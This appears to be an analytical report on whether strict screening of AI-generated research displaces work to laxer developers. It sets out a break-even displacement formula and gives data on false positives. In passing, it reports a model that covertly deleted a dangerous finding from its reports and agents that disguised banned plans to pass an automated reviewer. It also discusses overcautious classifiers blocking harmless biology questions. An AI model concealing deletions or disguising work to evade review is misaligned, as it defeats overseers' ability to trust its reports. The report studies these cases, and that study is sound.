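# Does strict screening of AI-generated research push the work to less restricted developers and countries?

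## Automated research and how it is screened

In automated research, AI systems do most of the work, from choosing experiments to writing up the results. Research on AI itself is the easiest kind to automate because its experiments run entirely on computers, but similar systems already propose hypotheses in biology and medicine. Some of what they can find is dual-use, meaning it has legitimate uses but could also be used to cause serious harm. Some developers therefore screen this research by checking requests to a model, or the papers and code it produces, for dangerous content before passing them on.

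One objection to strict screening is that it moves the work to a laboratory, country or downloadable model with weaker controls instead of stopping it, and so raises total risk. Judging this objection requires knowing at which stages of producing a paper screening can happen, and what people do after it stops them.

### From idea to paper

The first system to automate the whole research process, from idea to finished paper, was the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers in Britain and Canada. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A user names a subfield of machine learning. The system lists research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan of experiments, and searches a database of published papers to discard ideas too close to existing work. Then it writes and runs the code for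 the experiments. It keeps many versions of an experiment in a branching tree, marks those that crash or produce faulty plots, and mostly extends the branches that look best. After the experiments, it fills in a conference template section by section, with figures and references, and passes the paper to an automated reviewer that scores it by a major conference's guidelines. A run takes from several hours to more than fifteen.

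With the organisers' consent, the team also submitted three generated papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were machine-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. The workshop was less selective than the main conference, accepting about 70 percent of submissions compared with 32 percent, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, but they did not edit the papers.

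*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) presents Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which take on a narrower problem and search for solutions much more intensively. Each run targets one known fault with public tests, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, in a small language model. Four agents first survey the literature. Five more, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel. Each proposes a training method, writes a short paper describing it before seeing any results, trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and gets a score from a separate evaluator. The agents post their results and code to a shared forum and try again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one,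 depending on the fault.

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for the same tests. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150. The contest was uneven because the researchers could not revise what they handed in, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky results. On three of the seven faults, the human baseline was also weak, as no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. Chen and colleagues read the results as evidence that agents can supply promising methods at a scale humans cannot match, but decline to call the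 exercise a direct comparison.

In an earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents to work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. After 800 cumulative hours, at a total cost of roughly $18,000, the agents had recovered 97 percent of the performance lost to weak supervision, compared with 23 percent for methods that two of the researchers had tuned over seven days. On a production model, however, one of the top methods yielded a gain within the noise. Many groups outside the large developers could afford $18,000, provided they had a model able to do the work.

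Models of the same generation did far worse on research that has no automatic score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use, and had the papers' original authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of the papers they produced were clear rejections because they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and stuck with approaches that weren't working. Stronger models have come out since, so this mid-2026 result doesn't establish a lasting limit.

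### Where a screen can act

Screening can start with the research request. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses for scientists to test in the laboratory. The system screens each research goal on entry. Because a harmless goal can still lead to dangerous hypotheses, it also screens the hypotheses and never shows the user the unsafe ones. Checks like these are part of the software between the user and the model, and whoever runs that software decides what it lets through. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, published on Schneier on Security, calls this software the "harness".

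Developers also train models to decline certain requests, so a model can refuse without any outside filter. In automated research, this may happen after the model already has a result. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, told models that they were research agents with a verified discovery and that their reports often leaked to the military. One discovery was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 percent of its reports, and in 57 percent of runs it deleted the finding without disclosing the deletion. Three other models rarely deleted anything, and disclosed it when they did. The scenario was artificial and the detail about the military was a strong hint, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, but the runs show that a model can delete a result before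 any human reviewer sees it.

The last point at which research can be screened is the finished paper or code. *SafeScientist* (2025) combined checks on requests with an ethical review of the output. In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended it into a prototype that examines the idea, the experiment, the draft and the final version, carrying earlier warnings forward. At each stage, the prototype recommends proceeding, modifying, flagging or blocking. It follows the whole project because steps that look harmless can add up to a dangerous one. They report that its check on sequences of steps caught 78.8 percent of the cases that step-by-step monitors missed. The AI Scientist, which has no comparable screening, rejected at most 2 percent of a set of high-risk research tasks, whichever of four models it ran on.

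Any of these checks can also stop harmless work, so what happens after a flag matters a great deal. A reviewer can release the result, edit it, delay it, restrict it to vetted readers (as trusted-access programmes restrict some models to vetted users), or withhold it. Editing and delay often occur together. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described a project with Microsoft which found that AI tools could alter protein sequences enough to evade some of the industry's safety screens. The two companies published their report only after long review. Diggans observed that the most cautious reviewers tend to have outsized influence, since information is removed from a paper until everyone is satisfied.

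Releasing only part of a work is another form of editing. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how easily public posts can sway AI search engines, reports its measurements but withholds the templates for producing such posts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) would limit outright controls on release to exceptionally dangerous procedural information, because suppressing scientific capabilities broadly could impede medicine, public health and defensive research.

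All five choices assume that the work goes before a reviewer. At the National Academies workshop, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that some developers of biological AI tools post models and results on their own websites. He said they have "completely sidestepped this entire process".

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud provider, so that company can read requests and answers, refuse a request, quickly tighten a filter or close an account. The more open-ended version of The AI Scientist used hosted models, with OpenAI's o3 searching for ideas and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code. A team that builds on hosted models is also subject to the provider's screening, as *Automating ML for Science* (2026) notes of its own research agents.

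Anyone can download an open-weight model's "weights", the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own computers. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests or leave dangerous material out of the training data. The company EvolutionaryScale, for example, removed millions of viral sequences from the data for its protein model ESM-3. After release, the developer cannot see the requests people make to their copies or recall those copies.

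Anyone with a copy of a model can also retrain it. Chen and colleagues trained small open-weight models to better resist harmful requests, and each attempt took about half an hour on one chip. Someone else with the same access can train the models to resist them less.

Screening an open-weight model is not technically hard. Swaminathan and colleagues tested their screen on three open-weight models, which they ran on their own machines, and on GPT-4o, which they accessed through OpenAI's service. It performed about equally well on all four. But they had installed the screen on their own machines themselves and could have removed it. A cloud company that serves an open-weight model to customers can screen the traffic, but the model's developer still cannot.

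Hosting does not guarantee screening either. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that AI laboratories have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). A developer may therefore screen its customers' research more strictly than its own.

An automated research system is easy to move from one model to another. Yamada and colleagues published the AI Scientist's code and ran it with a range of models. Someone whose hosted model refuses a task can run the same code with a different model, though the quality of the work may drop if the replacement is weaker. The automated reviewer's scores for the AI Scientist's papers rose steadily with newer underlying models.

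### What happens to stopped work

Suppose a screen refuses a request or holds back a paper. Four things can follow:

- The people behind the work abandon it.
- They wait, and the work goes ahead later in the same place, perhaps after a review like the one Twist Bioscience and Microsoft went through.
- They rework it until it passes.
- They, or others, do it elsewhere: with another developer, in another country, or on an open-weight model.

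Only work done elsewhere counts as displacement, and the share of stopped work that ends this way is the displacement rate. For example, if a developer stops 100 projects and their owners drop 60, postpone 15, rework 15 and take 10 to another model, the displacement rate is 10 percent. A project can change category over time, since a team that has waited three months may lose patience and take its work to another model.

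Reworking is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it can remove the danger or merely hide it. The SciTrace prototype tries to remove it by suggesting a safer alternative when it flags a step, such as a different organism for the experiment, so that the project can go on. In Chen and colleagues' study, monitors caught rule-breaking in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in eight of those the agent had tried to disguise a banned plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. The rules were about cheating on the tests, not dangerous content, but a determined user could disguise dangerous work to get past a content screen. Disguised work that gets through has not been pushed elsewhere, but the screen has not made anyone safer.

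Little is known about how often each outcome occurs for finished papers, because screening finished AI-generated research is new and hardly anyone has documented it in practice. *SafeScientist* and SciTrace are research prototypes whose builders tried them on prepared tasks. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer grades scientific quality. Human review is also under strain. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that AI-generated manuscripts already outpace the systems for evaluating them.

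Most of the evidence therefore concerns requests. *SciHazard* (2026), for instance, tests models with 2,400 harmful and 600 safe scientific queries and involves no finished papers. Applying such findings to withheld papers requires caution. Someone whose question a model refuses can ask another model within a minute. When a reviewer withholds a paper, its authors already know the result, but an outsider who wants it has to redo the research. Refusal records also end at the refusal, so a developer normally cannot tell whether the user gave up or typed the same question into a model running at home.

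## The argument and the condition under which it holds

Work can move elsewhere without total risk going up. To conclude that strict screening makes the world more dangerous overall, a critic needs four premises:

1. Strict screening stops work that people value and that lighter screening would have let through.
2. People then do much of that work elsewhere.
3. Controls at the destination are weaker.
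4. The extra risk at the destination is greater than the reduction in risk at the screened developer.

The conclusion fails if any one of these is false. If the screen stops no work that anyone wants to do, there is nothing to move. If people abandon the stopped work, its risk disappears. If the destination has equally good controls, a project is no more dangerous there than it was at home. Even if work moves to a laxer place, total risk can fall, because some of the stopped work never reappears and the work that stays behind may have become safer. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* gives an example from crime prevention in which a target area has 100 fewer crimes after a police operation and a comparison area has 50 more, leaving 50 fewer overall. The objection to strict screening is that it causes what criminologists call "malign" displacement, which makes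 matters worse, rather than "benign" displacement, which leaves less harm than before.

Writers on AI regulation often assert, without measuring it, that strict rules will push work to places with looser ones. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who docked a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax. He writes that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome "might move development" to a country with fewer restrictions, and that avoiding safety rules could then become a competitive advantage. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues more broadly that AI regulation tends to shift harm from visible actors to opaque ones and from centralised to decentralised infrastructure. Supporters of more control also see this risk. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes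 bank-style safety buffers for AI laboratories and lists regulatory havens and work pushed underground among the ways the scheme could fail.

None of the three offers data, and research on crime gives reason not to assume that strict screening pushes the work elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, studies have consistently found that displacement of crime is the exception and that, where it occurs, it tends to be smaller than the gains. AI research may well move more easily, because crime depends more on place than a request to a model does, but a critic still has to show that it moves.

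Some cases fit the first three premises but not the fourth. In July 2026 the company Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, needed to analyse data from a break-in by an AI agent. Leading American models refused because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), and the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The work was valuable and moved to a model with looser limits, but it was defensive, so doing it there probably reduced risk. The security consultant Lukasz Olejnik told AsiaOne that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. That is a real drawback of screening, but it comes from blocking useful work, and it would be larger if the defenders had found no other model to use.

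Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that a developer should screen less, because there are other ways to respond to displacement. The analyst Shrenik Kothari, also quoted by AsiaOne, accepts that American guardrails give competitors an opening, but wants developers to change who gets access to which capabilities instead of removing the guardrails. Mehta suggests shared international baselines and export controls that penalize countries for staying outside those baselines. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects a related argument, drawn from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that regulation gives up strategic position without a matching gain in safety. It replies, in part, that regulated development need not prevent research.

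### The break-even rate

The fourth premise compares two amounts of risk, and a short formula shows what the comparison depends on. It uses six quantities:

- *W* is the amount of work that strict screening stops at the screened developer.
- *K* is the amount of work that stays there.
- *r₀* is the expected harm per unit of work at that developer under light screening.
- *r₁* is the expected harm per unit of the work that stays, under strict screening.
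- *rₐ* is the expected harm per unit of displaced work at the destination.
- *d* is the displacement rate.

Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. A unit of work can be a request, a session or a whole project, as long as the unit is the same throughout.

Under light screening, the developer does all the work, and the expected harm is (*W* + *K*)·*r₀*. Under strict screening, the work that stays causes *K*·*r₁* and the displaced work causes *d*·*W*·*rₐ*. Subtracting the harm under light screening from the harm under strict screening gives:

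change in risk = *d*·*W*·*rₐ* − *W*·*r₀* − *K*·(*r₀* − *r₁*)

Here *d*·*W*·*rₐ* is the harm that reappears at the destination. The amount *W*·*r₀* is what the stopped work would have caused at home if it were of average danger, and *K*·(*r₀* − *r₁*) is the reduction in harm from the work that stays. Setting the change to zero and solving for *d* gives the break-even displacement rate:

break-even rate = [*r₀* + (*K*/*W*)·(*r₀* − *r₁*)] / *rₐ*

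Total risk rises only if the actual displacement rate is higher than the break-even rate. If strict screening does not change the risk of the work that stays, *r₁* equals *r₀* and the break-even rate is *r₀*/*rₐ*. With a destination four times as dangerous as the original developer, strict screening then raises total risk once more than a quarter of the stopped work moves. Any reduction in the risk of the remaining work raises the break-even rate, and raises it most when the screen stops only a small share of all the work. If the destination is no more dangerous than the original developer, the break-even rate is at least 100 percent, so moving the stopped work cannot raise total risk.

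The three cases below show how much the answer can vary. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real developer. Each case starts with 100 units of work, with *r₀* = 1 and *rₐ* = 4, so total risk under light screening is 100.

| Share of work stopped | Harm per unit of remaining work (*r₁*) | Break-even rate | Total risk if nothing moves | Total risk if everything moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
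| 5% | 0.5 | about 2.6 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| 5% | 0.95 | about 0.49 | 90.25 | 110.25 |
| 40% | 0.95 | about 0.27 | 57 | 217 |

When the screen stops 5 percent of the work and halves the harm from the rest, the break-even rate is about 260 percent. At most 100 percent of the stopped work can move, so displacement cannot reverse the gain. If the screen stops 5 percent of the work but reduces the harm from the rest by only 5 percent, strict screening backfires once about half of the stopped work moves. If it stops 40 percent of the work for the same 5 percent reduction, it backfires once about 27 percent of the stopped work moves.

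In both the critic's worst case and the developer's, the work moves to the same place, with the same weak controls. The cases differ in how much work the screen stops and how much safety it provides in return. Showing that other developers are careless is therefore not enough to show that strict screening backfires. The objection also applies much more strongly to a developer that blocks large amounts of harmless work than to one with a precise screen.

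### When the destination changes too

Economists have studied the same problem for carbon taxes. When one country raises its tax, some polluting production moves abroad. The leakage rate is the resulting rise in foreign emissions divided by the cut at home. In this report's terms, the leakage rate is the displacement rate divided by the break-even rate, so a leakage rate above 100 percent means the policy has backfired.

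Bolz, Naumann and Richter (2024), in *Unilateral Environmental Policy and Offshoring*, built a model of two countries in which this can happen. Firms differ in productivity, and only the most productive can afford to move the polluting part of their production abroad. When the home country raises its carbon tax, the next firms to leave are the cleanest of those that had stayed. Their arrival raises wages abroad while the foreign carbon tax stays the same. Hiring workers to reduce pollution therefore becomes more expensive relative to polluting, and the relocated production becomes dirtier. A tax rise at home still lowers global emissions if the two countries' taxes were close, but increases them if the gap was already large.

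In screening, too, *rₐ* may not be fixed. A developer that tightens its rules could drive out the more careful users first, or send a destination so much new work that its controls get worse. Nobody has shown that either happens in AI research, and the wage mechanism has no obvious counterpart there. Still, the model gives a reason to think that a gap in strictness might do harm only when it is large.

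Bolz and colleagues also describe a 2005 model by Babiker in which leakage exceeds 100 percent for a different reason. Production that moves abroad increases competition there, and foreign output grows by more than the amount that left. A similar effect in AI research would weaken the reassuring case in the table. Leakage cannot reach a break-even rate of 2.6 if people only move existing work, but a destination that gains users and money might start projects that nobody would otherwise have begun.

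A restriction in one place can also reduce harm elsewhere. Bolz and colleagues discuss another model, in which firms trade finished goods but cannot relocate production, and a higher tax at home reduces foreign emissions because demand falls. Similarly, police operations sometimes reduce crime in areas they did not target, which criminologists call "diffusion of benefits". Strict screening would likewise lower risk at other developers if they copied a successful screen, but the formula can only add risk there.

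Measured leakage is usually far below 100 percent. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, a working paper on manufacturing, puts the median across pairs of countries and sectors at about 3 percent and the average at 14 percent, with much higher rates in small open economies and heavy-emitting sectors such as basic metals. These figures are a poor guide to the rate for AI, because moving a steelworks takes years and a great deal of money, while switching models may take a minute. But they do show that leakage can be a serious problem in some sectors even when the average is low.

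The carbon study does not conclude that countries should give up on ambitious climate policy. In its model, a charge on the carbon in imports removes the leakage, though it increases inequality between countries. *When national climate policy leads to a migration of CO2 emissions* (TU Dresden, 2025) reports Bolz as saying that the team was arguing for more global cooperation.

Rules can also backfire when no work moves to other developers or countries. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety standard that binds only the specialists can leave the final products less safe than no standard would. This result concerns a weak, misplaced rule, so it does not support the claim that strict screening backfires.

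### Direct and indirect risk

The simple formula treats all stopped work as alike, which can make its results misleading. Suppose the screen stops 5 percent of the work and the harm per unit of the rest falls by half. If this happens because screening makes the remaining projects safer, as the SciTrace prototype tries to do, the break-even rate of 2.6 stands.

But suppose the screen does nothing except remove the most dangerous projects. The five units it stops must then have caused 52.5 of the original 100 units of harm, or 10.5 each. Setting *rₐ* at 4 would mean that these projects become less dangerous when they move, which contradicts the premise that controls at the destination are weaker. If the weaker controls make the same projects four times as dangerous, *rₐ* is 42 and the break-even rate falls back to 0.25. In general, when a screen only removes work, the break-even rate is the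 harm the work would have caused at home divided by the harm it causes at the destination.

It is therefore better to count dangerous and harmless work separately. Dangerous work that moves to a less restricted developer or country creates direct risk, because someone may be able to carry out a harmful project there. Harmless work that moves adds almost no direct risk, but it can create indirect risk because the destination gains revenue, data and experienced users, and may use them to build stronger models that somebody later misuses.

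Suppose a strict screen stops one dangerous project and four harmless ones. The dangerous project has an expected harm of 10 if it goes ahead at home and 20 if it moves elsewhere. If it has a 30 percent chance of moving, the screen reduces its direct expected harm from 10 to 6. If 80 percent of the harmless projects move, the overall displacement rate is 70 percent. Someone who sees only that overall rate, and assumes that every kind of project moves equally often, would conclude that the screen raised direct expected harm from 10 to 14, because 70 percent is above the break-even rate of 50 percent.

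The opposite error is also possible. If the two rates are reversed, so that dangerous work moves 80 percent of the time and harmless work 30 percent, the overall displacement rate is only 40 percent, but direct risk rises by 6. Dangerous work may be at least as likely to move as harmless work. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it expected people who could profit from cyberattacks to try hard to get round its safeguards. People that determined would presumably also try other models.

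In the example where direct risk falls by 4 units, an average of 3.5 projects move. Indirect risk would cancel this gain only if each of them strengthened the destination enough to add more than about 1.1 units of harm. That is over a tenth of the harm the dangerous project would have caused at home, which seems a lot for a single harmless project, but indirect effects could build up over thousands of them.

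Zhipu's success shows why the indirect effect is hard to measure. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.2 had climbed the usage charts on developer platforms, that Zhipu had raised about $4 billion in a share sale, and that its stock had risen nearly nine-fold since January. Hugging Face's public endorsement helped. But GLM-5.2 also came close to the leading American models in coding at a lower price, so Zhipu would have won many of these customers even if no American model had refused a request.

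Serving such users can also strengthen competitors. Anthropic screens for "distillation", which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model, because it could spread nearly equal capabilities without the safeguards. It also screens requests for help with building frontier language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says such help could speed up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. If that reasoning is right, refusing these requests reduces indirect risk even when the people who made them go elsewhere, because they leave with less help than they wanted. Refusing ordinary harmless work probably increases indirect risk, because the help would have given away little and the refusal sends a customer to another developer.

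### Weaker models, delay and lost benefits

The danger at a destination depends on its models as well as its controls. If it lets through four times as many dangerous projects but its models can complete only a quarter of them, *rₐ* is no higher than *r₀*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". As long as that is true, a user turned away from Fable 5 cannot do equally dangerous work with another developer's models, and the threshold for backfiring is high. Fable 5's advantage shrinks as other models improve, so a screen that clearly reduces total risk one year may not do so the next.

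Delay has a similar effect if it gives defenders enough time to act. A team that must set up an open-weight model or find a new provider loses time, and defenders can use that time to fix software or prepare treatments. If a six-month delay let them prevent half the harm that a project would have caused, *rₐ* for that project would halve.

The formula also assumes that stopped work either moves or disappears. If a fraction *q* of it instead returns to the same developer after a wait or a revision, with an expected harm of *r_q* per unit, the change in risk needs an extra term, *q*·*W*·*r_q*. That term is close to zero if the revision removed the danger and large if the revision only hid the danger.

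The argument so far leaves out the value of research that nobody does. When Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with frontier AI development, at first without telling users, critics objected mainly to the secrecy, but some also warned of lost research. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led the company's work on an AI scientist, said such limits would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected instead that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research, increasing its advantage over everyone else.

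If the average benefit of a stopped project is *b*, and a displaced project is as useful as it would have been at home, society loses (1 − *d*)·*W*·*b* in benefits from screening, before counting any work that returns. This loss shrinks as *d* rises. A critic can therefore complain that strict screening destroys valuable research or that it sends the research to places with weaker controls, but cannot count both harms in full for the same project. As *d* rises, the stronger complaint shifts from lost research to weaker controls.

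### Which quantities can be measured

The break-even rate depends on relative rather than absolute amounts of harm. Dividing through by *r₀* leaves three quantities: the share of work that screening stops, the proportional improvement in the remaining work, and how many times more dangerous the displaced work is at the destination. A critic also needs to know the actual displacement rate to compare it with the break-even rate. The evidence on all four quantities is about requests to models, not withheld papers.

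Developers can count the requests their safeguards stop. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, and Goldman cites the company's estimate that the limits on frontier AI development would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The session figure overstates *W* because flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model from the same developer, and many users presumably accepted its answers.

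Averages like these also hide large differences between fields. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so the share of work stopped was close to 100 percent for biologists. With so little work left, even a large improvement in the safety of that work would barely raise the break-even rate. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests, mostly by letting through harmless questions. After the update, Fable 5 still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, the areas of biology where displacement matters most.

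The simple formula is of little use for a very narrow screen. If 0.03 percent of the work stops, *K* is more than 3,300 times *W*. With a destination four times as dangerous, the break-even rate is 25 percent if the remaining work is exactly as harmful as before, and about 108 percent if it is 0.1 percent less harmful. Nobody can measure harm that precisely, so it makes more sense to compare how dangerous the blocked projects would be at home and at the destination.

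Researchers can estimate part of the displacement rate from how people choose between models. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and found that stricter moderation by proprietary models lets lower-quality open-source models compete for risky prompts. Choosing between two answers is very different from moving a research project elsewhere, but the work shows that outsiders can study the question without a developer's private records.

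Refusal tests measure one component of *rₐ*. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), five of seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a software flaw, while three open-weight models refused ten, five and none of them. A refusal count does not show how much harm an answer would cause, or whether the model could have completed the task.

The improvement from *r₀* to *r₁* is the hardest to establish, because the harms that matter most are rare and screening is supposed to prevent them. Developers can test how many dangerous requests a screen catches, but to estimate expected harm they must also judge how many users would have gone on to do damage. Indirect risk depends on still longer chains of events. The formula is therefore most useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. For example, a reader can use it to work out what displacement rate and what difference in danger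 would make strict screening backfire, then check whether there is evidence for either.

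## How strict screening stops harmless work

Dangerous results are rare, so even an accurate screen can stop far more harmless research than dangerous research. Stopping harmless work makes nobody safer and gives researchers a reason to go elsewhere. Researchers whose work eventually passes may also have reason to leave if they wait weeks for a reviewer or can't predict or appeal decisions.

### Why most flags are false

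Suppose a developer's systems produce 10,000 results a month, of which 10 are dangerous. A screen catches 90 percent of the dangerous results and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 dangerous results and about 200 harmless ones, so about 96 percent of its flags are false.

If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1 percent, the screen flags the same 9 dangerous results but only about 10 harmless ones.

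| False-positive rate | Dangerous results flagged | Harmless results flagged | Share of flags that are false | Expert review at two hours per flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 9 | about 200 | 96% | about 418 hours |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 53% | about 38 hours |

The two-hour figure is an assumption. An expert might dismiss an obvious mistake in ten minutes and need days for a paper with code and laboratory protocols. The less precise screen requires 11 times as much review whatever the average review time is.

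The share of false flags also depends on how common dangerous results are. If one result in ten were dangerous, the screen with the 2 percent error rate would flag 900 dangerous results and 180 harmless ones, so most of its flags would be right. This is one reason to screen in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier (a small AI model that sorts content) that uses little computing power to read every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier can produce many false positives because its flags don't lead directly to refusals. The second check costs little money only because a machine does it. According to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, the first stage flags about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the whole system has a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent.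 Out of 10,000 harmless exchanges, roughly 550 would get a second check and 5 would end in a refusal.

### Waiting for a reviewer

The 418 hours of review would occupy 2.6 full-time experts, each working 160 hours a month. If the developer employs two, they clear 160 flags a month while 209 arrive. After six months the backlog is about 290 flags, and a newly flagged result waits nearly two months for review. With the more precise screen, one expert could do the month's reviews in a week.

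Such a wait is long compared with the time automated research takes. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked for at most 48 hours per run, so a two-month review would take about 30 times as long as the research. A person who has spent two years on a project might tolerate a two-month delay.

More automation makes the queue longer unless the screen improves or the developer hires more reviewers. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect a similar backlog in laboratories, where hypotheses will wait for experiments to test them once generating them takes almost no effort. Their argument is about physical testing, but expert review doesn't get faster either when machines write more papers. Ten times as many results, with the same error rates, would need 26 reviewers.

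### Published error rates

Measured false-positive rates range from 0.05 to 100 percent, largely because the test sets differ so much. The lowest comes from Anthropic's classifiers for requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the previous version refused 0.38 percent of production traffic and added 23 percent to computing costs, while the new version refuses 0.05 percent. These rates include correct refusals, so the share of harmless traffic refused should be no higher.

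Even so, a screen that wrongly blocks an average of 0.05 percent of requests could block 5 percent of harmless requests in one field, if that field makes up 1 percent of traffic and the screen makes no mistakes elsewhere.

Claude Fable 5 had a much more uneven record at launch. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an individual tester gave it 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of them. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, but 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry, 8 in college medicine and all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The safeguards also blocked no computer-security questions, but with only 15 tested, the true rate could still be as high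 as 18 percent.

Anthropic had expected many such errors. Its classifier has a "safety margin", Anthropic's term for requests that it blocks because they resemble dangerous ones, even though they are very likely harmless. The company judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. After launch, it rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. These changes produced the 85 percent cut in blocked biology requests.

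In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the decision to launch Fable 5 and send 5 percent of requests to a weaker model. He argues that Anthropic would otherwise have held Fable 5 back, so in practice all requests would have gone to the weaker model. That is a good argument for releasing Fable 5, but it doesn't settle whether screening pushes work to other developers. A biologist whose questions Fable 5 blocks will compare it with what those developers offer, not with an unreleased Fable 5.

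Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version had about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in the company's coding tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change rather than more accurate screening, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop ways to exploit them. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable in cybersecurity, and its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of the weaker Opus 5. If other developers do the same, harmless users will get the most false positives on the models they most want to use.

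OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. OpenAI tested the model without its additional safeguards, so the result doesn't cover errors by those safeguards. A biology test in the same document gives a rough idea of how often Astra refuses questions in a sensitive field. PhD scientists wrote 156 questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures. Astra scored 48.44 percent, or 63.46 percent after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment simply leaves out refused questions, Astra refused about 24 percent of them. Some of these refusals may have been correct, because OpenAI uses the test to look for potentially dangerous skills.

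### What counts as harmless

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without the rules for choosing the harmless cases. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes its rules in detail. The system checks plans for editing the human genome before anyone orders the DNA, and allows each plan, flags it for review or refuses it. Among other hazards, it checks for edits that could cause cancer by disturbing a nearby gene. That hazard is mainly a danger to patients, so the results are weak evidence of how well the system would catch work on weapons.

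BioFirewall flagged 6.8 percent of the harmless test set, or about 41 of its 605 entries. The set contained 600 sampled genes and five sites considered safe for inserting DNA. A gene had to be absent from both an independent list of hazardous genes and the screen's own list of cancer genes. Its function also could not be highly sensitive to losing one of its two copies.

These rules exclude many of the genes most likely to trigger the screen, so the test measures mistakes on easy cases. Ali and colleagues put 120 copy-sensitive genes with no known link to cancer in a separate group, where they counted a flag as correct and a refusal as wrong. BioFirewall flagged all 120 and refused none. But a researcher with a harmless project still has to wait after a "correct" flag. Counting those 120 flags as false positives would raise the false-positive rate to about 22 percent.

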